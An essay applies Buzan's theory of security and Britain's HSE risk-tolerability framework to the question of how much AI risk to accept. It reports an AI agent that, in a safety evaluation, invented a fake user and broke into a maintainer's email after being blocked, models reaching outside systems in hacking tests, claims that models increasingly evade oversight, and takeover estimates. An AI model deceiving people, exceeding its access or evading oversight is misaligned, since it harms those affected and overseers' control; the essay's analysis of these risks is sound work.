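# Buzan's concept of security and the question of how much AI risk to tolerate

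## What does it mean to tolerate a risk from AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) brings large benefits and some chance of catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, records that people already use AI in healthcare, scientific research and education. The companies that build the most capable systems describe the danger in strong terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the October 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the prospectus also warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry,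 could cover.

Anthropic and its competitors sell their models anyway. Anyone who releases such a system, or permits its release, accepts some level of risk, whether or not they state a figure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that, by deploying a model, could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon by following the model's instructions. Postponing the decision also means accepting risk, because people keep using the systems in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in ineffective rules, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave its population exposed.

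### The basic terms

A risk is the probability of a harm together with the severity of that harm. In everyday speech, people often leave out one of the two. A spectator who watches a racehorse gallop at a high fence may call the jump risky even though the horse will probably clear it, because a fall would be nasty. This example comes from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), a guide for the general public by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety. In HSE's account, an estimate of risk consists of a probability, the event it refers to, and the severity of the consequences.

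A threat is a possible source of serious harm to something valued, whether or not anyone intends the harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat do damage, and people can reduce it without changing the threat. An unusually high tide threatens central London, and the low ground beside the river makes the city vulnerable. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, lowered the risk of a flood without changing the sea. Safety regulators tend to use the word "hazard" where writers on international security use "threat". *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive's guide to how it makes decisions, defines a hazard as a thing's inherent potential to cause harm, and risk as the chance that the hazard will hurt someone.

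The referent object is the thing whose security is at stake, such as a person, a state or humanity. One event can endanger several at once. If thieves copy a company's most capable model, the company loses property and its home state may lose a military advantage. If the thieves run the model without safeguards, they may also endanger people everywhere. A claim that some level of AI risk is too high is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who or what is at risk.

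Tolerating a risk is different from finding it acceptable. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit, on condition that someone watches it and reduces it where practicable. When HSE revised its guide, for example, traffic was killing more than 5,000 people a year in Britain. People kept using the roads, while engineers designed them to reduce accidents and Parliament passed traffic laws for the same purpose. Lightning, by contrast, is a risk that regulators call broadly acceptable, meaning it is so low that they normally ask for no further reduction. HSE put the yearly chance of lightning killing any one person at one in ten million, and beyond a few simple precautions, the risk doesn't affect how people behave.

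Drivers choose to take the road and benefit from the journey, but much of the risk from AI falls on people who never chose it. HSE saw the same problem with industrial risks such as dams, which endanger the people living just below them and supply others who live far away. It held that the final judgement about such a risk belongs to the people who bear it and cannot be left to experts alone. Even when a society is willing to tolerate a risk, some of its members may not agree.

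Under HSE's definition, people who tolerate a risk are also confident that someone is controlling it properly. With AI, that confidence is hard to justify. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that its models were getting better at circumventing oversight and that their capabilities might advance faster than it could develop safety measures to match. Anthropic also admitted in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that its ability to measure how well its models' behaviour matches what it intends "may decline". A society that goes ahead without good grounds for confidence is running the risk but not yet tolerating it in HSE's sense.

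### Three kinds of danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks are the effects of wide use across a society, such as lost jobs and a decline in critical thinking. These may be serious, but the argument about catastrophe mostly concerns three other kinds of danger: malicious use, malfunctions in which people can still intervene, and malfunctions in which they no longer can.

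The first is deliberate misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. Anthropic noted in its prospectus that attackers have already used AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious programs and evade detection. The second is an accident, a failure that nobody intended and that people can still stop or repair. For example, four Anthropic models got into outside parties' real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills, and the company found no evidence that they had pursued goals beyond the tasks it had set them. The third is loss of human control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This would happen if a system copied itself onto computers that its makers could not reach and defeated every attempt to shut it down.

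There is no sharp line between accidents and loss of control. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) describes a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A Claude agent, a model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, posted malicious code on a public software site to complete a challenge. When the software's human maintainers blocked it, the agent invented a second user to vouch for the code and broke into a maintainer's email. It was deceiving people and working against them, which is what makes loss of control frightening. But it was still pursuing the task it had been given, and investigators could work out afterwards what it had done. Under the definitions above, this counts as an accident, though one much closer to loss of control than a program crash is.

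### The state of the argument in late 2026

Estimates of the danger from loss of control have moved quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still contained the judgement that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, on evidence published before December 2025. In November Paul Christiano, who invented a standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by declaring "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, gives Christiano's definition of the term. In a takeover, AI systems that pursue goals decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. If development continues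 as fast as possible, he put the chance of a takeover within the three years at "something like a coin flip". (He also spoke of death by "AI accident", by which he meant loss of control and not the repairable kind of failure described above.)

A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano sits on the board of the foundation connected with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but was speaking as a private citizen. Other prominent figures have given similar numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer after whom the lectures are named, called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according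 to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

HSE's three parts of an estimate are useful here because these figures do not describe the same event. Hinton and Amodei were talking about the end of humanity, and neither figure, as reported, comes with a date. Christiano was talking about a takeover, which some or most people might survive. His two numbers also rest on different assumptions. A steady 10% a year would add up to about 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). His coin-flip figure is well above that, but it assumes development at full speed, and he expects much of the danger to come after the first year. These are all personal judgements. No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody can count past cases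 as HSE could count road deaths.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay published in the same week as the lectures. They accept that advanced AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They criticise people who would defend existing institutions against any disruption, as well as those who assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will remove all such bottlenecks. They find that assumption among both the industry's chief executives and its fiercest critics.

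The two positions lead to different priorities. Christiano wants to slow the growth of the threat. Kapoor and colleagues want to reduce vulnerability, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever anyone does. They regard alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as one defence among many, and resilience as the most neglected. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a sufficiently capable system could get round the bottlenecks. Slow institutions offer little protection if people really would be as helpless against such a system as one person against an army, but if the bottlenecks hold, they give people time to repair weaknesses.

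### Two lines that are easy to confuse

Barry Buzan, a British international relations theorist, made his name with his 1983 book *People, States and Fear*. In his work of the 1980s, he argued that security is a better guiding idea than power or peace because people can manage insecurity but cannot abolish it. According to a widely repeated summary of that work, the study of security is about which threats a society can tolerate and which need immediate action.

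Deciding how much AI risk to allow involves two dividing lines. The summary seems to offer a method for making that decision, but it includes only one line, with tolerated threats on one side and urgent ones on the other.

The emergency threshold is the point at which a threat leaves ordinary politics and calls for immediate, exceptional action. A government may then evacuate a city, suspend normal procedures or send in the army. The tolerability limit is the level of risk above which a regulator forbids an activity, whatever its benefits. HSE rules out any activity above that level unless its operators can change it enough to bring the risk down. Koessler and colleagues call a limit of this kind on AI a "risk threshold", stated as a probability and size of harm. Under such a threshold, a model might be barred from raising the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than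 a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold stands in for a risk threshold and is stated as something a model can do. Most of the limits that AI companies have written are capability thresholds.

A risk can exceed the tolerability limit without being an emergency. For example, a regulator may find that a planned chemical plant would put its neighbours in too much danger and refuse the licence. The company then redesigns the plant or gives it up, and all of this is routine. An emergency can also arise when there was nothing for a regulator to forbid, such as when a storm floods a town. The same distinction applies to AI. If a company's tests show that a new model would make a biological attack too likely, the company can withhold the model, which is an ordinary, if expensive, business decision. If thieves then steal the model, a government may have to act within hours and with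 powers it does not normally use.

Confusing the tolerability limit with the emergency threshold leads to mistakes in both directions. Someone who takes the emergency threshold for the tolerability limit will tolerate every danger short of an emergency, including dangers far greater than a regulator would allow from a factory. The opposite mistake is to think that every refused licence justifies exceptional powers. Christiano's estimate shows how far apart the two thresholds are. A person who believes there is a 10% chance of takeover within a year can conclude that developers should not be running such a risk, and still has to decide whether the remedy is an agreement among companies or emergency action by the state. Christiano has called on developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, a view he admits few others share. He also thought a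 pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

Applying Buzan's idea to AI therefore requires establishing which of the two thresholds his work describes. If it is the emergency threshold, his work may help determine when a danger from AI justifies exceptional measures, but deciding how much risk is too much will require another source.

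## Why did Buzan place security between power and peace?

Buzan suggested his argument about power, peace and security in the introduction to *People, States and Fear* and developed it a year later in *Peace, Power, and Security* (1984). The article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Peace Research* on alternative defence, while the United States and the Soviet Union were deploying new nuclear missiles in Europe. Buzan thought that scholars of international relations had split into two camps whose quarrel no longer produced new ideas, and that the concept of security could combine what was sound in each.

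### One problem and three responses

Buzan starts from insecurity, which he sees as the problem behind almost all interest in international relations. Insecurity begins with individuals, who may fear a violent neighbour, their own government or a nuclear war. One person can do little about most of these dangers, so people set up organisations with more resources, such as insurance companies, political movements and states. When these organisations compete, they add to the insecurity that people formed them to reduce.

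Buzan concentrates on the fear of war. Nuclear weapons had given humanity the means to destroy itself, but governments still dealt with one another in ways that had always made war a normal tool of policy.

Writers who start from power are mostly Realists, who see international politics as a struggle among states. They try to guide each state towards its greatest advantage. Writers who start from peace, whom Buzan links with Idealism, want to end insecurity by removing the causes of war. The security view, in Buzan's words, "rejects the notion that the problem of insecurity can be solved". A government that adopts it looks for ways to meet states' legitimate concerns without making them more afraid of one another.

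Buzan argues that insecurity cannot be abolished because two of the conditions that make war possible, anarchy and the arms race, will last.

### Why anarchy and the arms race last

In international relations, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. In Buzan's account, anarchy doesn't strictly cause wars, but it leaves each state responsible for its own safety, with nobody to stop a war, while the arms race gives states the means to fight one.

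Buzan has a theoretical and a historical reason for expecting anarchy to last. Without a higher authority, every state has to struggle to preserve itself, and each one that succeeds unintentionally helps to preserve a world of separate states. Historically, the system of sovereign states had lasted for more than three centuries, and its membership had tripled in the three decades before he wrote. Neither world trade nor the growing destructiveness of war had dissolved the borders between states, and the United Nations supported the system instead of replacing it. As he expected, there is still no government above states, and there are more of them now than in 1984.

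The arms race has two causes. One is the security dilemma, a term that goes back to Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority over them worry about attack, so they acquire power to protect themselves. Their power alarms their neighbours, who arm in turn, and nobody feels safe enough to stop. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet strong enough for that could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade. German leaders were well aware of this threat, which British leaders often overlooked.

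The other engine, which Buzan calls the real one, is the advance of knowledge. Even if states stopped provoking one another, civilian science would go on revealing new ways to make weapons, as theoretical physics had done with the atomic bomb. Once people know how to build a weapon, he argues, they can build it quickly, so destroying the existing stock does little to reduce fear. The Soviet government reasoned this way early in the nuclear age, when it turned down American proposals for nuclear disarmament. The Americans had tested a bomb and the Soviets had not, so if both sides disarmed and the Americans then cheated, the Americans would have a head start. In a disarmed world, states would worry about who could rearm first and about civilian goods that an attacker could quickly turn into weapons of mass destruction. Buzan's examples are jumbo jets and chemical poisons. The only way out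 would be to suppress existing knowledge and prevent new knowledge, and he thought no political movement could ever impose that.

This is the most contestable step in the article. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people can't write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. In June 1945 a spy gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Part of the delay came from the difficulty of producing plutonium in a country that war had devastated. In the mid-1990s the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced bomb designers. MacKenzie and Spinardi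 conclude that if such people retired without training successors, later designers would have to repeat much of the original process of invention. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, makes the erosion of these skills part of a plan for disarmament that states would find hard to reverse.

The evidence counts against Buzan's claim that weapons follow quickly from knowledge. If rearmament takes years, other states have time to notice and respond, and disarmament is worth more than he allowed. But the evidence doesn't overturn his conclusion, because MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their evidence even strengthens the Soviet objection, because a country whose engineers have already built a bomb has an advantage that others can't get from documents. And a government would let its last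 designers retire only if it trusted its rivals to do the same, and anarchy makes that trust hard to establish.

### Fixed, but open to change

Buzan avoids the Realists' conclusion by separating the existence of anarchy and the arms race from the forms they take. Their existence is fixed on any timescale that matters to policy, but their forms vary enormously, and so does the amount of insecurity they produce.

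Buzan describes a spectrum of anarchies. In the most primitive, states are internally unstable and don't recognise each other's right to exist. Each state holds as much territory as its strength allows, and war is frequent. In a highly developed anarchy, states treat each other as political equals, agree on principles for drawing borders, and stay out of each other's domestic affairs even when their ideologies are far apart. They are also internally stable, since neighbours are tempted to intervene in a state that is falling apart. Buzan placed the world of 1984 somewhere in the middle. His books call the developed end of this range "mature anarchy", a term Buzan and Hansen also use when they look back on his work of the period in *The Evolution of International Security Studies* (2009).

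Buzan also thinks anarchy has advantages. It protects independence, self-determination and cultural identity, and it suits a species with no agreed ideology on which to found a world government. Without that agreement, a world government would have to be imposed by conquest, which he expects would be extremely bloody.

Weapons vary in a similar way. A military balance is unstable when the side that strikes first expects to gain more than it loses. It is stable when every government expects to lose far more than it could gain by attacking, even if the governments hate each other. Jervis gives an example from 1914. The armies of the European powers believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation, so each had a reason to attack as soon as war seemed likely. The governments were just as hostile at sea, but mines, submarines and coastal fortifications favoured the side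 that waited, and when war came the navies prepared to defend themselves.

### How the three views compare

Buzan then examines what each view reveals about anarchy and the arms race, and what it hides.

| | Power view | Peace view | Security view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | An unpleasant reality that states must accept | A harmful condition that people can remove or easily override | A preferred form of political relations, open to both conflict and harmony |
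| The arms race | Permanent, with military strength as the ultimate test of power | Removable, with weapons as a leading cause of war | Permanent, with weapons producing both order and disorder |
| Weakness, according to Buzan | Competition that defeats its own purpose | Proposals that states will not adopt | Too complex to win mass support easily |

The power and peace views have more in common than their supporters admit, since both assume that relations under anarchy are bound to be hostile. Realists conclude that states must compete, and advocates of peace conclude that the world must get out of anarchy or overcome its effects. Buzan accepts that anarchy will last but rejects the shared assumption, because anarchy can take a range of forms and not all of them need be hostile.

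Each camp also tends to fail in its own way. Realists worry more about losing a war than about having one, so they favour building up arms, and other states respond by becoming the threat that Realists expected. Advocates of peace worry more about war than about defeat, so they underrate governments' reasons for wanting weapons. When their proposals come to nothing, the disappointment makes Realism look right. Buzan saw both failures in arms control. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved little because each side gave too much weight to its own interests, while supporters of a plan to make the Indian Ocean a "zone of peace" had given too little weight to what individual states wanted.

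### The rule and its two test cases

Buzan concludes from this comparison that a state that wants military security must give equal weight to reducing its own vulnerabilities and reducing the threats it perceives from other states. Since those threats are partly a reaction to its own behaviour, it must also find ways to protect itself that don't make others feel more threatened. His two examples of such protection are territorial defence and nuclear deterrence.

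Territorial defence means making a country hard to occupy without acquiring forces that could invade anyone else. Jervis lists measures of this sort, including fortifications, early warning systems and a railway gauge that differs from the neighbours'. A country that relied on them would be less vulnerable and no more threatening, as Buzan's rule requires.

But weapons are rarely so easy to classify as offensive or defensive. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, point out that a shield can be part of an attack if its owner also carries a sword. The administration of George W. Bush justified missile defences as protection against a limited attack from states such as Iran and North Korea. Critics at home and abroad replied that a country with missile defences could strike first with its own nuclear missiles and then shoot down the few fired in return. Jervis had accepted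 part of this objection thirty years before, noting that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons to cover the battlefield. Still, he thought some forces were almost wholly defensive, especially those that can't move. A government can therefore follow Buzan's rule to a greater or lesser degree, but it can't count on its neighbours to see its forces as it does.

Nuclear deterrence fits the rule much less well. It is meant to prevent an attack by ensuring that the attacker would be destroyed in return. Jervis argues that the results resemble those of a strong defence. Two rivals can both have a force that would survive a first strike, and neither gains by attacking early in a crisis. The cost is also fairly low. In 1978 the United States spent less than 1% of its national product on deterring a direct attack. Buzan hoped that the major powers could find a balance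 of nuclear forces in which each side paralysed the other. He wrote that if deterrence reduced the incentives for major war to zero, that would be one form of perfect outcome.

Yet this kind of deterrence works because neither side can protect itself. Each country's cities remain completely vulnerable, and each country threatens the other with annihilation. In terms of Buzan's own rule, deterrence removes only the motive for attack and leaves the vulnerabilities and the means in place. That may be a good arrangement, but it differs from making a country hard to invade.

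Buzan says that war can come by accident or through misunderstanding, so some risk remains even when no state has an incentive to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence is stable and the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1 in 1,000 each year. Over a century, the chance is about 10% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the chance over a century is about 63%. In both cases the major powers have no incentive to attack and are managing their insecurity, but Buzan gives no way to judge whether either level of risk is low enough.

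### Does the middle position follow?

Buzan calls his conclusion "realist-idealism". A realist-idealist accepts that anarchy and the arms race will last and works for a much better world within them. Buzan hoped this would end the swings between excessive realism and excessive idealism that the historian E. H. Carr had described in *The Twenty Years' Crisis*.

The core of Buzan's argument holds even if no Realist or peace researcher fits his description. If anarchy and the arms race are permanent, policies that require their removal will fail, and if both can take better or worse forms, governments have good reason to work towards the better ones.

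His claim that security is a distinct third position is weaker. He admits that anyone who generalises about such large literatures is "in permanent risk of tipping into caricature", and his own article contains some evidence against the claim. He says that world government had not been at the forefront of thinking about peace since at least the early 1970s. In a note he mentions Jeremy Bentham and Richard Cobden, who dominated that thinking in the early nineteenth century and wanted a world of independent liberal states with no government above them. He also finds that the more liberal Realists and the more conservative peace researchers were already doing security-minded work. Politicians were taking up similar ideas. In 1982 an international commission led by the Swedish statesman Olof Palme had promoted "common security", the idea that the main dangers, nuclear war among them, were problems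 that all states shared. By 1984 others already held much of Buzan's middle ground, and his contribution was to say what they had in common and give them a name.

Buzan's treatment of Herz raises a similar doubt. Buzan credits Herz with the only earlier attempt to make security a central concept, and says it failed partly because Herz treated security as a result of power relations and neglected it as a motive. That is hard to reconcile with Herz's opening pages, in which groups pursue power because they want to be safe. Buzan also acknowledges that Herz tried to combine the two traditions under the name "Realist Liberalism". Buzan is more persuasive about timing. Herz published at the height of the early Cold War, when superpower rivalry made the power view look like a simple description of the facts.

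In the introduction to *People, States & Fear*, which he revised at the end of the Cold War, Buzan gives the same account at greater length and credits others more. He names Jervis as the main writer to revive the security dilemma in the late 1970s. He also explains why security was neglected as a concept. During the Cold War it seemed to be little more than another word for power, and the Idealists who might have developed it preferred the grander idea of peace.

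A more serious challenge is that a position between two others can still be wrong. Booth and Wheeler sort theories of the security dilemma into three kinds of reasoning. Fatalists think that states can never escape competition for security, mitigators think they can soften it for a time, and transcenders think that people could in principle build a global community of trust. Buzan's 1984 argument is a mitigator's, and it has opponents on both sides. Rosato (2026) restates the pessimistic case in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finding that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always leads them to compete. If he is right, anarchy among great powers has far less room to improve than Buzan believed. Transcenders would object that people made anarchy and could remake it, however unlikely that looks now.

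Buzan and the pessimists disagree about how much states can achieve while anarchy lasts, a question that has to be settled with historical evidence. One of Jervis's cases partly supports both sides. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. This made each country harder for the other to attack. The arrangement followed Buzan's rule for about a decade, but less than ten years after that the two countries were at war. The outcome fits Buzan's view that the danger of anarchy lies in the possibility of sliding back. But it also suggests that states can lose a developed anarchy faster than they can build one.

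### What the argument leaves unmeasured

Buzan calls the problem "insecurity" and his own answer "security", so readers might suspect him of assuming his conclusion. He replies in a note that the resemblance is an accident of language, and that he chose the word because it captures an important motive for behaviour. That answers the charge of circular logic, but starting from insecurity still favours his answer. Some peace researchers were as concerned with poverty and injustice as with war, and they might not have agreed that insecurity was the problem everyone shared.

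The same note describes security as an "essentially contested concept", meaning one whose definition people will always dispute because it involves their values. In the introduction to his book, Buzan adds that such concepts indicate a general area of concern and acquire a definite meaning only in particular cases. He likewise says that the details of a security policy for anarchy, or for the arms race, depend on the specific case, and he leaves them out of the article.

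Buzan therefore gives no measure of how much insecurity is too much. He can say that one anarchy is more developed than another and that states should move toward the more developed kind, but not how far they need to go or how much risk they may run on the way. He also does not sort threats into tolerable and urgent ones, although the popular summary suggests he does. His views on when a threat calls for action are in his books.

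Jervis came closer to the question of how much security to seek. He observed that people who agree about a danger may still differ over how much they would give up for a little more security. Buzan cites Jervis's article for its analysis of weapons but does not take up this point.

Buzan does give a reason for tolerating some insecurity. Pavleski, in *Re-thinking Security Through the Prism of the Security Studies Approach*, reproduces a passage from the 1991 edition of *People, States and Fear* in which Buzan says that under anarchy security can only be relative, never absolute. A state that tries to make itself completely safe alarms its neighbours, and their reaction leaves it less safe than before. In the same passage, Buzan says the whole framework would need redefining if the world ever moved out of anarchy. His case for tolerating some insecurity therefore depends on there being rivals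 who can become alarmed and respond.

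## When, for Buzan, does a threat demand immediate action?

The popular summary of Buzan's work, which divides threats into tolerable and urgent ones, cites Buzan (2000), *"Change and insecurity" reconsidered*. This is the opening chapter of *Critical Reflections on Security and Change*, a collection in which scholars looked back on security studies since the 1980s. The chapter's title refers to a 1981 essay in which Buzan criticised strategic studies, the study of military force. The summary often appears alongside his argument about power and peace, which comes from an earlier work.

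The formula is another writer's paraphrase of Buzan, and its word "tolerate" is ambiguous. It could mean leaving a threat to ordinary government, or living with a risk for the sake of a benefit, as drivers do. Buzan's other writings are a better guide to his views. In *People, States and Fear*, he examined the properties that make a threat serious. From the 1990s, he and colleagues in Copenhagen looked instead at how people come to accept something as an emergency.

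### What makes a threat intense

In chapter 3 of the 1991 edition of *People, States and Fear*, Buzan says the intensity of a threat depends on five factors: how specific its source is, how near it is in space and time, how likely it is, how grave its consequences would be, and how much past events have made people sensitive to it. The more intense a threat is, the stronger a government's case for treating it as a matter of national security.

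The table applies these factors to tanks on a country's border and rocks falling from space, two dangers Buzan mentioned in an interview years later.

| Factor | Fifty tanks on the border | A large asteroid that nobody has yet detected |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Specific: one neighbour and its army | Diffuse: any of a large number of objects |
| Distance | Close | Probably far away |
| Time | Days or weeks | Perhaps many thousands of years |
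| Probability | High, if the neighbour is hostile | Very low in any one year |
| Consequences | Up to conquest | Up to a global catastrophe |
| History | Strong, if the neighbour has invaded before | Weak: no impact in recorded history has destroyed a city |

Intensity in this sense differs from risk, since probability and severity are only two of its five factors. Suppose a known armed group has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 1,000 people this month, and a new disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people sometime in the next century. The average loss is 100 deaths in each case (0.1 × 1,000 and 0.001 × 100,000), but the armed group is a much more intense threat because it is close and everyone knows who it is.

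It often makes sense to deal with the nearer threat first, since there is less time left to stop it. The effect of history is harder to defend. A country that has been invaded may watch its old enemy too closely, and past experience cannot alert it to a danger with no precedent. Buzan also does not weight the factors. They show which of two threats is more intense when they all point the same way, but they cannot settle a case like the asteroid, where the consequences are enormous and every other factor is weak.

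Buzan describes threats ranging from the trivial and routine, through the serious but routine, to the drastic and unprecedented. He considers where national security begins on this range a political choice, not an objective fact. A government that sets the threshold too low risks paranoia, wasted resources, aggressive policies and damage to political life at home, while one that sets it too high may fail to prepare for a major attack until it is too late.

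Military threats tend to be among the more drastic. In *People, States and Fear*, Buzan explained that they emerge "very swiftly" and provoke outrage at unfair play, and that a defeated state is subject to the conqueror's will. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) highlights this passage because it hints at what all security problems might have in common. If economic or political pressure could overturn a state's political order as completely as an invasion, it would be a security problem too.

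It is much harder to tell when an economic threat demands immediate action. Stone (2009), in *Security According to Buzan*, quotes Buzan's observation that risk, aggressive competition and uncertainty are the normal condition of a market economy. A firm that goes bankrupt has suffered a serious loss, but the market is working as it should. Stone's example is the financial crisis that was under way as she wrote. The US government treated the banks' troubles as a threat that demanded immediate action, while Americans argued about which other parts of the economy deserved rescue.

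A government can also lessen the harm a mistake would do by reducing its country's vulnerabilities. A country with strong flood defences, for example, can wait longer before ordering an evacuation than one without them. The right threshold for acting therefore depends partly on how well a country has prepared.

### A line that is hard to place

Buzan returned to the problem in "New Patterns of Global Security in the Twenty-First Century", also published in 1991. Stone opens her paper with the key passage. Buzan wrote that the bottom line of security is survival, but that security also reasonably includes many concerns about the conditions in which people live. At some point these concerns are no longer urgent enough for the "security" label and become part of the everyday uncertainties of life, and he called locating that point "one of the difficulties of the concept".

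For Buzan, a threat counts as a security issue when it is serious enough to warrant emergency action and exceptional measures by governments, including the use of force. He was unsure which threats meet that standard.

Smith (1999) describes in *The Increasing Insecurity of Security Studies* how other scholars argued about the same boundary. In 1983 Richard Ullman complained that governments focused on military threats and neglected other dangers that might be more harmful. In 1989 Jessica Tuchman Mathews proposed that national security should include natural resources, the environment and population. In 1990 Daniel Deudney replied that calling every large-scale evil a threat to national security would "drain the term of any meaning".

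Ullman and Deudney could both be right. A danger may kill as many people as a war and still call for a different kind of response, such as a public health programme that runs for decades. Deudney objected to calling environmental damage a security threat, and he could do so without denying that the damage was serious.

The label matters because it is politically powerful. In the introduction to his book, Buzan recalls a Cold War warning from Arnold Wolfers, an international relations scholar, that "national security" had no precise meaning, so anyone could use it as an attractive and possibly misleading name for whatever policy they preferred. Buzan took this as a reason to develop the concept. He and Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, later worked out a theory to explain the use of the label.

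### How people come to accept an emergency

Wæver asked what makes something a security problem. His answer borrows the idea of a speech act from the philosophy of language. A speech act is something people do by speaking, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. In the same way, Wæver argued, a representative of the state who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

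Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which sorts public issues into three categories. An issue is unpoliticised when the state does not deal with it and the public does not debate it. It is politicised when it belongs to ordinary public policy, so governments take decisions and spend money on it. It is securitised when people accept it as a threat to survival that justifies emergency measures. The book describes securitisation as a move that takes politics "beyond the established rules of the game" (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept*, 2025).

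A disease of farm animals could pass through all three stages. At first it might concern only farmers and vets. It would become politicised when a parliament debated whether to pay for vaccines. The government would have securitised the disease if it persuaded the country that its food supply was about to collapse, and sent soldiers to seal off whole regions without the usual legal procedures.

A leader who makes such a claim doesn't automatically succeed. As McDonald (2008) points out in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, securitization depended mostly on the speaker in Wæver's first version of the theory. The 1998 book gives more weight to the audience. It calls the leader's claim a "securitizing move", which becomes a securitization only if the relevant audience consents.

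In an interview for Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada during the Iraq war (*Video Interview Barry Buzan*), Buzan said that a security issue combines a big threat to something a group of people values highly with a call for extreme or emergency measures. The people making the call tell others that "we have to do it now and quickly", or something precious will disappear or be seriously damaged. Wæver called this "panic politics".

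By this test, much of what armies do has nothing to do with security. Buzan's example was Denmark's decision to send soldiers to Bosnia as peacekeepers. The work could be dangerous, but nothing that Danes valued was about to disappear, so he regarded the decision as normal foreign policy. But a threat to the environment or to a group's identity could be a security issue even if no soldiers were involved.

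A warning about AI can contain one part of the formula without the others. When Christiano warned of an AI takeover, he described a threat to humanity's control of its own future, but he mainly asked for steps that developers could take themselves without suspending normal law. In the 1998 book's terms, he was arguing about a politicized issue. If he asked a government to seize the laboratories, he would be making a securitizing move, and securitization would follow only if the audience whose support the government needed agreed.

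### Paranoia, complacency and asteroids

Buzan told his Canadian interviewer that societies, like individuals, can be paranoid and see threats where none exist. Societies can also be complacent and fail to recognise real ones. These errors are close to the two problems he had described in *People, States and Fear*, where a government might set its trigger too low or too high.

The 2003 Iraq war is an example of the first error. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) cites President George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. The securitization worked in the sense that enough people accepted it for the war to go ahead, but inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons after the invasion.

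Buzan's favourite example of the second was the danger from asteroids. Scientists know roughly how often rocks of different sizes hit the Earth, and increasingly where the larger ones are. He said that the technology to deal with them existed and that the cause had natural supporters in companies that would win contracts, enthusiasts for space travel and people worried about the planet. Hollywood had made popular films about the danger, and world leaders might have welcomed a project that all countries could share. Yet nobody had securitized asteroids and most people did not worry about them, and Buzan admitted that he did not know why.

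He also claimed that a person was more likely to die from an asteroid impact than in an aircraft. Aircraft crash every year and almost nobody has ever died from an impact, so a claim like this depends on averaging over extremely long periods. To illustrate, if an asteroid killed a quarter of the people alive once every 500,000 years on average, each person's chance of dying that way would be 1 in 2 million a year (0.25 ÷ 500,000), or about 1 in 25,000 over a life of 80 years. The annual chance would be five times the figure HSE gave for lightning.

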